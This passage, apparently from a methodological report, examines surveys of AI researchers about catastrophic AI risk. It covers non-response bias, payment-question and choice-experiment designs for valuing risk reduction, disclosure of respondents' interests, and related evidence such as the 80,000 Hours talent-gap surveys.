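The best-documented attempts to reach a broad sample of AI researchers are AI Impacts' surveys. For the December 2024 round, the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, seeking people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people responded, or about 10%. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580, and published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026.

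The 472 removed respondents made up 23% of the responses. If the same share of all the invited addresses belonged to the wrong people, only about 15,300 belonged to the right ones, and their response rate was still about 10%.

For the main wording of the question about extinction or severe disempowerment, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. The three versions of the question together drew 1,489 answers, with a mean of 18.2%. Of those respondents, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

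The median on the main wording had doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but the mean had risen proportionally less, from 16.2%. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their minds. The response rate had also fallen from 15% to 10%, with almost the same number of invitations, so some of the change could come from a change in who replied.

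Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who reply to a survey would answer differently from people who don't. A low response rate allows for this bias but doesn't prove it exists. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how the 2023 survey tried to limit it, and says the other surveys were very similar. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit because of the questions about catastrophe.

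The team also paid respondents. In a 2023 pilot, it offered $50 to a random 5% of its list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. It also sent most recipients an advance notice and four reminders. Reminders seem to matter a great deal, since the response rate in 2022 rose from 8–9% before the later reminders to about 17% by the end.

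AI Impacts also looked for bias in the results. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the list. People with a first degree from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and those who replied gave higher risks, so their lower response rate probably pulled the estimate down. The strongest check used only respondents who had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk was 5%, the same as everyone else's. This makes it hard to argue that worried enthusiasts produced the 2023 result. It can't rule out that researchers who find the subject silly deleted the email and would have answered 0%.

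Portfolio reports AI Impacts' view that the 2024 sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the sample was drawn. More money and reminders cannot fix this, because researchers who don't publish at those conferences are never invited. A valuation survey would need a separate sample of company staff, with the results reported separately. Companies could supply the names, but employees might then suspect that their managers would see the answers.

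### How far could non-response move the result?

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 findings on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter called lilly objected to the 15% response rate. Lilly suspected that unconcerned researchers had ignored the survey, and noted that some leading medical journals want a response rate of at least 60%. By lilly's estimate, AI Impacts had paid respondents about $138,000. Lilly suggested offering $100 each to perhaps 4,000 randomly chosen researchers, which would cost $120,000 if 30% took part.

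Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, asked lilly how large the bias was supposed to be. He thought it implausible that concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, because the survey was presented as being about progress in AI and even the largest differences between demographic groups, such as academia and industry, were only about 1.5-fold.

The same calculation works for the 2024 figures. Of every 100 respondents, 51 put the risk at 10% or more and 49 put it lower. If the 51 came from a group three times as likely to respond, they count for only 17 when the analyst corrects for it. The true share is then 17 ÷ (17 + 49), or about 26%. In general, if a share *s* of respondents hold a view and people with that view are *r* times as likely to respond as others, the true share is

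*s* ÷ [*s* + *r* × (1 − *s*)]

| How likely researchers at 10% or more were to respond, compared with the rest | True share at 10% or more |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |

For the threefold case to hold with an overall response rate of 10%, about 20% of the concerned researchers and 7% of the others must have replied. That is a big difference for an invitation that didn't mention danger. Even then, a quarter of the field would put the chance of something like extinction at 10% or more. But the table covers only ratios that somebody thought reasonable. Without any assumption about the 90% who didn't reply, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

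A larger sample doesn't correct for differences in response rates. The sampling error on 1,489 answers is about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, while a threefold difference in response rates moves the result by 25. The Cybernews poll that Playtech reported had only 103 respondents, so its sampling error would be nearly 10 points even with a random sample. A modest random sample with a high response rate would be more informative than either survey.

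It is uncertain whether paying respondents would achieve that response rate. Grace told lilly that AI Impacts had already tried $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the drop was statistically significant. Perhaps neither $50 nor $100 is enough to attract someone who earns $500,000 a year, since they make about $60 in the 15 minutes that the survey takes. AI Impacts has since said that one way to estimate the bias is to pay some respondents much more than $50.

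Suppose a team offered $500 each to 200 researchers drawn at random from the full list, and 60% accepted. The team would spend $60,000 and get 120 answers, with a sampling error of about 9 points. That would be precise enough to distinguish a true share of 51% from one of 26%, at least among researchers who would accept the offer.

Researchers can also recruit respondents in person. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a survey whose organisers approached random attendees at AI conferences in 2018, collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses, a rate of 40%. This rate isn't comparable with AI Impacts' 10%, because the 406 had already agreed to take part and anyone who declined in person isn't counted.

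### Why prices are more exposed than probabilities

A valuation survey can use the same vague invitation, but respondents will soon learn what it is about. AI Impacts needs only a sentence or two to ask for a probability of extinction. A valuation questionnaire has to describe the catastrophe, the programme that would reduce its risk and the tax that would pay for the programme. Interviewers in the *Exxon Valdez* study needed almost 20 minutes to do this for an oil spill. Researchers who think the danger is imaginary may quit during such a long description. Asking everyone for a probability estimate early would at least let the analyst compare those who left with those who stayed.

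People may also take part, or refuse to, because of how others will use the results. In 2024, AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they had declined. Of the 12 who replied, two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including support for slowing AI down. Twelve replies are weak evidence, but both supporters and opponents have a stronger motive to take part or refuse when a government might use the result to justify a tax than when the survey asks only for a forecast.

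Selective response can distort the average amount people would pay more than the average probability they give, because a probability cannot exceed 100% but a few people can offer enormous sums. If 10% of researchers would pay $20,000 for a given reduction in risk and the other 90% would pay $200, the true mean is $2,180. If the high payers are three times as likely to respond, they make up 25% of the sample and the sample mean rises to $5,150. The median stays at $200, but an analyst who wants a total for the whole population needs the mean.

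Differences in income can bias the result the other way. *Forecasting AI Progress* found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it. Willingness to pay changes with salary, though forecasts may not change much. Suppose that half of all researchers are academics who would pay $500 and half are company staff who would pay $2,500 because they earn five times as much. The true mean is $1,500, but if academics are 1.5 times as likely to respond, the survey mean will be $1,300. The analyst can correct this error by giving company staff more weight, because each researcher's employer is on record, but there is no such record of how worried the non-respondents are.

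### Recording employers and shareholdings

When the Palisade interviewers brought up marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious, because a lab pays Phuong's salary. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expected to go public soon, and that some sceptics thought frightening warnings made AI look powerful and worth investing in. But a shareholder could also want to play down the danger, since strict rules might delay a profitable product. So we can't tell which way someone's answer leans just from knowing that they own shares.

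A survey can record respondents' interests in enough detail to check them. It should ask for current and recent employers, because some people leave over the issue in question. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work at Anthropic, told Palisade he left because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind would leave if the work there did not reduce the risks. A sample of only current staff would include Nanda but miss Ladish. The survey should also ask whether respondents work mainly on safety or on making systems more capable. Safety specialists have interests of their own, since more concern about catastrophe tends to bring them more grants and jobs.

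For shares and options in AI companies, broad bands would be enough, such as under $10,000, $10,000 to $100,000, $100,000 to $1 million, and over $1 million. Respondents should include holdings they cannot yet sell, and estimate what fraction of their household's wealth the total represents, because a $200,000 stake matters more to someone with no other savings than to a millionaire.

It should then ask how the respondent expects the proposed programme to affect the value of those holdings. A researcher with $2 million in shares who thinks safety inspections would lower their price by 5% would expect to lose $100,000 before paying any tax. Refusing to pay even $10 in tax would then be understandable, but without the extra question the analyst might mistake the refusal for indifference.

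These questions belong after the valuation, so that thinking about their shares doesn't influence what people offer. To protect respondents' identities, the published data should merge small groups, since only a handful of people may work on safety at a particular company and hold more than $1 million of its stock. The analyst can use the answers to report prices with and without respondents who have a large stake. Dropping those respondents altogether would remove many of the people who know most about frontier systems.

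The survey team also has to disclose its own interests. AI Impacts' 2023 survey was paid for by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work to reduce catastrophic risks. AI Impacts answers that such funding has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. This concern would be harder to answer for a valuation survey, because a high value for safety is an argument for giving more money to the causes such funders support. Publishing the questionnaire and analysis plan before collecting answers, as AI Impacts did with its analysis plan in 2023, would make it harder to steer the result.

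## Asking for a price: payment questions and choice experiments

The draft question about safety inspections asked for the highest tax at which the respondent would vote for the programme. Few people have considered what a basis point of extinction risk is worth to them, so most would have to make up a number on the spot. The question's format can then change that number a good deal. Economists have tried several formats, and each has its own bias.

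### Open questions, lists, votes and follow-up bids

An open question lets respondents write down any sum. Each answer gives the analyst a complete figure, which is useful when there are few respondents. But people find open questions hard. Bateman et al. (1995) compared them with repeated bidding and yes-or-no questions, and concluded that the uncertainty open questions cause is a major concern.

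Open questions also give people a reason to misstate what they would pay. A researcher who wants the inspections, and doubts that anyone will collect the tax, could write $1 million to push up the average. Another who expects the programme to go ahead anyway, and fears being charged based on the answer, could write zero. Johnston and colleagues report that economists now use open questions less, partly because so many answers are either zero or unrealistically high.

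A payment card makes the task easier by listing amounts, such as $0, $100, $500, $1,000 and $5,000, and asking respondents to pick the most they would pay. But people without a settled view take hints from the list. Someone who picks $500 because it is in the middle might have picked $20,000 from a list that ran up to $500,000. AI researchers have no everyday price to compare with, so this bias could be large.

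Most economists now prefer a question that names one amount and asks for a yes or no. The survey team draws the amount at random for each respondent, so one person might vote on a tax of $1,000 and the next on $20,000. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) describes a consensus that this format is the "gold standard". Its main advantage is that respondents have nothing to gain by lying. If the tax is $5,000, a person who values the programme at $8,000 should vote yes and a person who values it at $3,000 should vote no, and neither can change the price by exaggerating. Economists call such a question incentive compatible, but it is so only if respondents think that their answers could affect the decision and that everyone will have to pay if the programme goes ahead.

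The disadvantage is that each answer reveals little. Someone who says yes to $5,000 might be willing to pay at most $5,001, or as much as $5 million. Respondents may also treat the amount as a hint, assuming that a programme with a $20,000 tax must be better than one with a $1,000 tax.

To learn more from each person, a survey can follow a yes with a higher amount and a no with a lower one. A researcher who accepts $5,000 and refuses $20,000 has a limit between the two. Some surveys keep changing the amount until the respondent's answer changes. But the opening amount tends to pull later answers towards it, and the second price can make people suspicious. Someone told that the programme costs $5,000 may wonder why it now costs $20,000, and vote no in protest. Someone who refused $5,000 and then hears $1,000 may conclude that another refusal will bring the price down further.

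Johnston and colleagues note that a follow-up question need not spoil the answer to the opening question, as long as respondents don't know it is coming. A survey of AI researchers could therefore base its main estimate on the opening answers and report separately what the follow-ups add.

### How researchers would pay

Respondents also have to accept the payment method. MARBEFES (2026), a marine research project's guide to these surveys, advises weighing how realistic the method is against the risk that people will reject it. An entry ticket is a natural way to pay for a trip to the coast, but it wouldn't work for a reduction in extinction risk.

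A tax has the advantage that nobody can opt out. But AI researchers live in many countries, and one in Toronto may doubt that a Canadian tax could pay for inspections in California. Another may be on a temporary visa and expect to leave before the tax is due. Others will object that AI companies should pay. Johnston and colleagues mention an alternative that could partly answer this last objection, an unavoidable rise in the cost of living. The questionnaire could explain that companies would pay for the inspections and raise prices throughout the economy to cover the cost, so that each respondent would lose a stated sum each year.

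A salary cut seems a more direct sacrifice for people in the industry. But it is hard to make believable, because a researcher whose employer cut salaries could move to one that didn't, and staff might suspect that the savings would go to shareholders. The same percentage cut would also cause some people more hardship than others. A 10% cut would take $4,000 from a doctoral student on $40,000, who might then struggle to pay the rent, and $50,000 from someone on $500,000, who would still live comfortably. For staff paid mostly in shares, a cut in salary alone may hardly matter.

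Donations are a believable way to pay, because AI safety charities already accept them. But anyone can leave the giving to others, and a researcher who already gives a tenth of their income might refuse to give more despite caring a great deal. Johnston and colleagues recommend against voluntary payments where there is an alternative, but respondents voted on a donation or other voluntary contribution in 22% of the published studies that Whitehead and colleagues examined. A partial remedy is to promise to start the programme only if donations reach a target, and to refund everyone otherwise.

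A question about what share of an AI company's budget should go to safety is easy to answer because it doesn't involve the respondent's own finances. But an academic who says that a company should spend 30% of its budget on safety gives up nothing, and a researcher at a rival company might even gain. Company staff could reject the question if they think their employer has plenty of money for safety but too few people who know how to spend it.

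Whichever method the survey uses, respondents will wonder whether their answers matter, because they won't believe that a poll of AI researchers decides a national tax. In research that Johnston and colleagues review, people answered truthfully only when payment was binding and they saw more than a weak chance of influencing the decision. If officials or funders will receive the results, the survey team can tell respondents which ones. It shouldn't pretend that a government has already proposed the programme, because Johnston and colleagues also warn against deceptions that could harm respondents or distort later research.

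Some researchers will want to support the inspections without paying for them, but a plain yes or no lets them express only half of that view. The survey could add a third answer, "I support the programme but not at this cost to me", which the analyst would count as a no to the price. Respondents would then be less tempted to vote yes merely to show concern about AI.

### From votes to a lower bound

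In an invented example, 400 AI researchers vote on a programme that would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The survey team assigns 100 of them to each of four one-off tax amounts, and 80% vote yes at $1,000, 60% at $5,000, 35% at $20,000 and 15% at $50,000.

The differences between the groups show roughly how people's maximums are spread, even though no individual has stated one. Because the team assigned the taxes at random, the four groups should be alike apart from chance. If 80% would pay $1,000 and only 60% would pay $5,000, about 20% must have a maximum between the two. The analyst doesn't know where in that range each maximum falls, so the cautious choice is to count them all as $1,000.

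| Highest tax the person would accept | Share of researchers | Value counted | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1,000 | 100% − 80% = 20% | $0 | $0 |
| $1,000 up to $5,000 | 80% − 60% = 20% | $1,000 | $200 |
| $5,000 up to $20,000 | 60% − 35% = 25% | $5,000 | $1,250 |
| $20,000 up to $50,000 | 35% − 15% = 20% | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| $50,000 or more | 15% | $50,000 | $7,500 |

The contributions add up to $12,950. This is the Turnbull lower bound, which economists write as the sum over all the taxes of

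*A*ⱼ × (*Y*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ₊₁)

where *A*ⱼ is a tax, *Y*ⱼ is the share who would pay it, and *Y*ⱼ₊₁ is the share who would pay the next tax up, or zero after the highest. The true mean should be at least this high, apart from sampling error, provided that nobody's value is below zero. That condition may fail for AI. A researcher who thinks inspections would do more harm than good might pay to stop them, yet the table counts this person at $0.

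Dividing $12,950 by 0.01, the one-percentage-point cut in risk, gives $1,295,000. If the catastrophe would kill the respondents and they were paying only to save themselves, each would be valuing their own life at about $1.3 million. If they were paying equally for three people in the household, the figure would be about $430,000 a life.

This is far below the official American figure of $10 million that Jones cites. But the invented survey could not have produced a value that high. Even if every respondent had voted yes to every tax, the lower bound would have been $50,000, the highest tax anyone was asked about, which implies only $5 million a life.

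More than half of the $12,950 comes from the 15% who accepted the highest tax, $50,000. Suppose the team had also asked a fifth group about a $200,000 tax and 10% had accepted. The 15% would then split into 5% counted at $50,000 and 10% counted at $200,000, and the lower bound would rise to $27,950 even though respondents' preferences had not changed.

A less cautious method, published by Kriström in 1990, draws straight lines between the points and counts each group at the middle of its range. Extending the last line until nobody would vote yes gives a maximum tax of $72,500. The mean is then about $20,000, over 50% more than the lower bound from the same votes. The median, the tax at which half would vote yes, is about $11,000.

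Whitehead and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by applying six formulas to 120 sets of votes rebuilt from 51 published articles. With tidy data from a textbook exercise, the six formulas gave answers between $18 and $21. With the much messier real votes, one formula gave negative values for 21 of the 120 sets. In the remaining 99, the average value ranged from 332 to 617, in a mixture of currencies, depending on the formula. On average, about 23% of respondents still voted yes at the highest price, so the analyst had to guess how much more they would pay. In 22% of the comparisons between prices, more people accepted the higher price than the lower one, which is probably often due to chance in small groups.

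The studies had 433 respondents on average, or about 71 for each price. With 100 at each price, the lower bound in the invented example has a sampling error of about plus or minus $2,600. A sample of 100 staff from frontier companies would leave 25 at each price, and the error would double to about $5,100. For such a small group, a payment card might be worth using despite its bias, particularly if the survey team gave half the sample a different list of amounts to see how much the answers changed.

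### Choosing between packages

A vote on one programme gives a price for the whole programme. If the programme would cut the risk by two points and delay AI by a year, the analyst can't tell how much each effect contributed to the price. A choice experiment can separate them. Respondents choose repeatedly between programmes described by the same few features, and the survey team varies each feature. Johnston and colleagues recommend choice experiments when decision-makers need to know the value of each feature. They prefer a single vote when people think of the change as a whole or when a few features can't describe it adequately.

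A card in an experiment on AI might look like this:

| | No programme | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2057 | 10% | 8% |
| One-off household tax | $0 | $10,000 |
| Delay to the benefits of advanced AI | None | 2 years |

The next card would offer a different programme, perhaps with a 5% risk, a $50,000 tax and no delay. The values a feature can take are called its levels. If risk, tax and delay each have four levels, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible programmes, and each respondent sees only a few. The levels have to vary independently, because if every programme with a long delay also had a low risk, nobody could tell which of the two had affected the votes.

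However, varying the attributes separately can make some cards hard to believe. A researcher who thinks that delay reduces the risk by giving safety teams more time may not accept that a ten-year delay would leave it at 10%. The researcher might then vote for that programme because of a benefit that the card rules out. The team has to explain before the cards how a delay could happen without making AI safer, or leave out the least plausible combinations.

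The usual analysis starts from random utility theory. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which used a choice experiment to study which ethical principles people want AI systems to follow, explains the theory's central assumption that each option would give a person some hidden amount of satisfaction, or utility, and that the person picks the option with the most. The analyst can't see everything that affects the choice, so the model adds a random term to the part of utility that the options' features explain.

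Take an invented set of results in which the explained part is

*V* = −0.40 × *R* − 0.02 × *C* − 0.10 × *D*

where *R* is the risk in percentage points, *C* is the tax in thousands of dollars and *D* is the delay in years. All three coefficients are negative because the average respondent dislikes risk, taxes and delay. On the card above, having no programme scores −0.40 × 10 = −4.0. The programme scores −3.2 for its risk, −0.2 for its tax and −0.2 for its delay, or −3.6 in total.

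The logit model turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The chance of choosing the programme is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*V* of programme − *V* of no programme))

Here the difference is 0.4, so the model predicts that about 60% of respondents would choose the programme. If the scores were equal, it would predict an even split. In a real survey, the analyst instead starts with the choices and uses a computer to find the coefficients that make those choices most likely.

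The ratios between the coefficients are more informative than any single coefficient, because all three shrink together if people choose more erratically. Lowering the risk by one point adds 0.40 to a programme's score. A tax of $20,000 lowers the score by 0.02 × 20 = 0.40, so the average respondent would pay $20,000 for that reduction in risk. A delay of four years also lowers the score by 0.40, so the average respondent would accept a four-year delay for the same reduction. One year of delay is therefore equivalent to a tax of $5,000.

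A ratio can be very unstable when its denominator is close to zero. If the tax coefficient could plausibly be anything from −0.03 to −0.01, a point of risk would be worth anything from about $13,000 to $40,000. This is a particular danger with well-paid respondents. If the highest tax on the cards is $1,000, researchers who earn $500,000 may ignore it, and the estimate of what they would pay for safety will be enormous. The taxes have to be high enough to change some of their choices.

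Averages can also hide disagreement over whether delay is bad at all. Suppose half of the researchers have a delay coefficient of −0.30 and the other half have one of +0.10, because they would like AI to slow down even if the risk stayed the same. The average is −0.10, which gives four years per point. This describes neither group, since the first would accept a delay of only 16 months for a point and the second would accept a delay with no reduction in risk. Johnston and colleagues advise analysts to allow for such differences as standard practice, for instance with a model that estimates separate coefficients for different groups.

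The basic logit model also makes the strong assumption that a new option takes the same proportion of votes from every existing option, which matters when a card offers more than one programme. Suppose half of respondents choose inspections and half choose no programme. The team then adds a second inspection programme that differs only in the name of the agency in charge. Most people who choose it would probably have chosen the original inspections, so "no programme" should keep about half the votes. The basic model instead predicts a third for each option, overstating support for inspections. More flexible models avoid this error, but the analyst has to make more assumptions about how preferences vary.

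### How many people, and how many cards?

Because each person makes several choices, a choice experiment needs fewer respondents than a single vote does. Under a rule of thumb from market research, the number needed is 500 times the largest number of levels of any feature, divided by the number of cards each person sees and by the number of varying packages on each card. With four levels, eight cards and one programme on each card, that is 500 × 4 ÷ 8, or about 250 people. Any group reported separately needs about 250 people of its own. That seems feasible for conference authors, since AI Impacts had 1,580 respondents in its latest survey, but it would be much harder for safety specialists at frontier companies.

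Showing each person 30 cards would reduce the number of people needed but would probably produce worse answers. Johnston and colleagues warn that repeated questions can tire respondents and lead them to take shortcuts, such as always choosing the lowest tax. Adding more features can have a similar effect. In studies they cite, people chose less consistently as the choices became more complex, even though the complex designs looked more efficient in theory. Early answers may also be less reliable because people are still learning what the features mean. If the survey team shuffles the cards for each respondent, it can compare the prices from early and late cards without mistaking tiredness for differences between the programmes.

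A dominated option, which is worse than the alternative in at least one way and better in none, can show whether people are reading the cards. For example, one programme might leave the risk at 10% for a $20,000 tax while another lowers it to 8% for $5,000, with no delay in either case. Anyone who picks the first programme has probably stopped paying attention. A person who clicks at random will pass this test half the time, so two such cards will catch more of these people than one.

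The test has to hold delay constant, because some AI researchers would consider a programme with a longer delay better, and the analyst shouldn't discard their answers as careless. The analyst should also leave the test cards out of the main model. With the invented coefficients, the gap between the two programmes is only 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the model predicts that 25% of people would choose the worse one, when in reality hardly any attentive person would. Including such easy choices makes people look more decisive about hard choices than they are.

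*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* argues that choice experiments are more reliable than other stated-preference methods because they resemble real decisions. Johnston and colleagues are more cautious. Studies comparing choice experiments with contingent valuation had mixed results, and differences in how the surveys presented their questions make the two methods hard to compare. Choice experiments about AI catastrophe also resemble real decisions less than those on most subjects do, because nobody has ever had to decide whether to pay a set price to lower the chance of human extinction from 10% to 8%.

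### Prices that people have put on AI risks

No published study appears to have used payment questions or choice experiments to estimate how much AI researchers or the public would pay to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe. The closest studies of the public either cover smaller risks or don't include a price.

Privacy is one of those smaller risks. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes a choice experiment in which subscription plans for AI assistants varied in price and in three unwelcome features. Users would pay $11.20 a month to stop people reviewing their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. The analysts calculated these sums as in the invented example, by dividing each feature's logit coefficient by the price coefficient. Respondents named price as their main reason for 38% of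 their choices, which shows that many of them took it into account.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports another experiment, in which participants bid for a label guaranteeing that personalised AI would not cause a data leak. Their average bid was close to the optimal amount in economic theory. Users of personalised AI bid more than non-users, contrary to the theoretical prediction. One suggested reason for the high bids is that the label removed all uncertainty, which real privacy labels may not do. No safety programme could honestly guarantee that AI will never cause a catastrophe. Researchers' answers also can't be checked against a theoretically correct payment, because researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would do.

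These experiments also concerned things people can buy for themselves. A customer who pays for a private AI assistant gets one whether or not anyone else pays, and so has no reason to wait for others. The same method can be used to value reducing the risk of AI catastrophe, but the sums from these experiments can't be applied to it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is closer in subject, reports that citizens strongly support regulation and generally put safety ahead of innovation, though the strength of these preferences varies between countries. This ranking doesn't show how much innovation people would give up for safety. Someone who puts safety first might give up only one new medicine to prevent a catastrophe, or might give up every new medicine.

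### What would make up for losing a colleague?

The best-known attempt to get prices from people who work on catastrophic risk was about staff. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives advice on careers that do good, surveyed leaders of organisations in the effective altruism movement, some working on AI safety and others on global poverty, animal welfare or building the movement. In *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), it asked leaders how much compensation would make up for a typical recent recruit not having been available to anyone for another three years. The following year, it asked about a recruit who had to stop working for three years.

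The table gives the results for both years, from 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018).

| | Senior hire, 2017 | Senior hire, 2018 | Junior hire, 2017 | Junior hire, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 24 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| 10th percentile | $500,000 | $380,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Median | $1 million | $3 million | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Average | $8.2 million | $7.4 million | $1.3 million | $1.05 million |
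| 90th percentile | $19 million | $20 million | $1 million | $3.21 million |

The question was open-ended and asked about willingness to accept, a combination that tends to produce very high answers. The original 2017 article gives a slightly different average for senior staff, $7.6 million, which falls to $3.6 million without one outlier. With 24 answers, that one person must have asked for roughly $100 million. The median for senior staff tripled in a year while the average fell, which is a reason not to read much into either change.

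The 2018 survey had 37 respondents, though not all answered every question. Most took part at a meeting of the movement's leaders in Oakland. One worked at OpenAI and one at DeepMind. 80,000 Hours thought many had answered quickly and might have had the previous year's published figures in mind. It also said they would have given different answers about money from their existing budgets than about extra donations, so the means of payment mattered here too.

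Many readers wondered how a junior employee could be worth so much more than their salary. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) offers several explanations. The leaders might have been wrong, because it is easier to picture losing a colleague than everything a million dollars could do. They might have believed that their recruits were far better than the next applicants. Keeping someone also saves the organisation from finding and training a replacement.

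The remaining explanation is the most instructive for a survey about AI risk. The high figures could mean that leaders placed a low value on extra donations, rather than a high value on staff. An organisation that can easily raise money has little use for more, so it will demand a huge sum for anything it values. Similarly, a safety team at a rich AI company might offer millions of dollars for a tiny reduction in risk because it isn't short of money.

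80,000 Hours drafted a new question to deal with this. A genie offers either to create a suitable job applicant or to give a sum of money to whichever organisations or people the respondent chooses. Respondents whose own organisation had enough money could send the sum somewhere more useful, so they would have less reason to name a huge figure.

Later rewording shows how much such details matter. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* put three versions of the question to 25 people at another meeting of the movement's decision-makers:

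| What the compensation is for | Junior hire, average | Senior hire, average |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second-choice applicant instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the job unfilled | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| The movement not gaining a person of this quality at all | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

For a senior hire, the highest average is 16 times the lowest. These answers are consistent, because losing a favourite applicant to another employer is much less serious than losing a person's whole career. But a reader who saw only the phrase "the value of a senior hire" could take it to mean either figure. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some complained that these questions were especially hard to understand.

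Another question in the 2018 survey came closer to putting a price on AI safety. It asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add to the community a person who could get a technical AI safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in the same field. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, and the middle 80% ran from $350,000 to $8.2 million. The median was $1.43 million for a person who could do research on AI strategy.

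80,000 Hours warned that these answers depended on what respondents thought the money would otherwise do. Some may have pictured Open Philanthropy cutting its other spending on catastrophic risks that year, and others may have pictured it giving up a global health grant 30 years later. To turn the answers into a price per basis point of risk, we would also need to know how much respondents expected one more safety researcher to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but the question did not cover this. An answer of $2.5 million would imply $250 million per basis point if the respondent expected a reduction of a hundredth of a basis point, and $2.5 billion if they expected a thousandth.

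## Asking about delay, research effort and acceptable risk

People could give up things other than money for safety. AI researchers have told pollsters whether they want faster or slower progress and whether they want more safety research. A group of American security officials has named the highest risk of catastrophe that society should accept. None of these respondents gave a price, but we can infer one from some of their answers if we make assumptions about what they had in mind.

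### Faster or slower?

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers favoured slower progress and the same share favoured faster progress. Portfolio reports that the share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. The total share favouring slower progress had not grown, since it was already about 35% in 2023, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. In the 2023 survey, 15.6% chose "much faster", about three times as many as chose "much slower".

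Reports from autumn 2026 give higher figures for slowing down. In a Cybernews poll that Playtech covered, almost four in ten favoured it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This combined figure is hard to use because it groups people who want a few extra months of testing with people who want the work to end.

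To infer how much a respondent values reducing risk from the answer "slower", we would need to know how much they think a delay would reduce it. Suppose a researcher believes that a year's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The delay is worth having if the catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as losing a year of AI's benefits. Answering "slower" therefore implies that the researcher puts this ratio above 100, and answering "faster" implies that they put it below. A colleague who thinks the same delay would lower the risk by only a tenth of a point would have to put the ratio above 1,000 to answer "slower".

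The pace question doesn't measure whether respondents believe that delay would reduce the risk. A researcher who answers "faster" may therefore dread extinction more than a colleague who answers "slower", but think that delay would do nothing to prevent it. Answers from different years are also hard to compare, because the question refers to "the current pace", which changed between 2023 and 2024. Researchers who always wanted the same speed could switch from "faster" to "slower" because the field had sped up.

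### More safety research, at the expense of what?

Among AI experts, safety research is more popular than slowing AI development. AI Impacts reports that 72% wanted more safety research in 2024, up only slightly from 70% in 2023. It also reports that about a third wanted "much more" in 2023, over double the share in 2016.

Respondents could easily agree that safety research should grow, because they didn't have to say by how much or what should shrink to make room for it. If AI companies used 2% of their computing power for safety research, a researcher who wanted 3% and one who wanted 30% could both answer "more". Respondents might also disagree about how much safety research already happens, or which projects count.

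An older question in the same series does name an alternative. Researchers rate how valuable it is to work on the alignment problem today, compared with other problems in AI. (Alignment means getting advanced AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.) But the answers only rank the problem. A researcher could rate alignment work as less valuable because the danger seems remote, because it is too early to make progress, or because enough people already work on it. Only the first reason suggests that the researcher would give up little to lower the risk.

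A fixed budget would make respondents trade one priority against another. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) asked American security practitioners to divide 100 points of funding among six areas where AI is combined with another technology. Software and cybersecurity received 22 points on average, compared with an even share of about 17. The other five areas, which included biotechnology and robotics, were within two points of an even share. If AI researchers divided 100 points between safety and other AI research, each point they gave to safety would leave one less for other research.

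Even this would not show how much researchers value reducing risk, because the split depends on what the last point given to each area would achieve. A researcher might give safety only 10 points because the first 10 would solve the urgent problems, and still think those 10 are worth more than the other 90.

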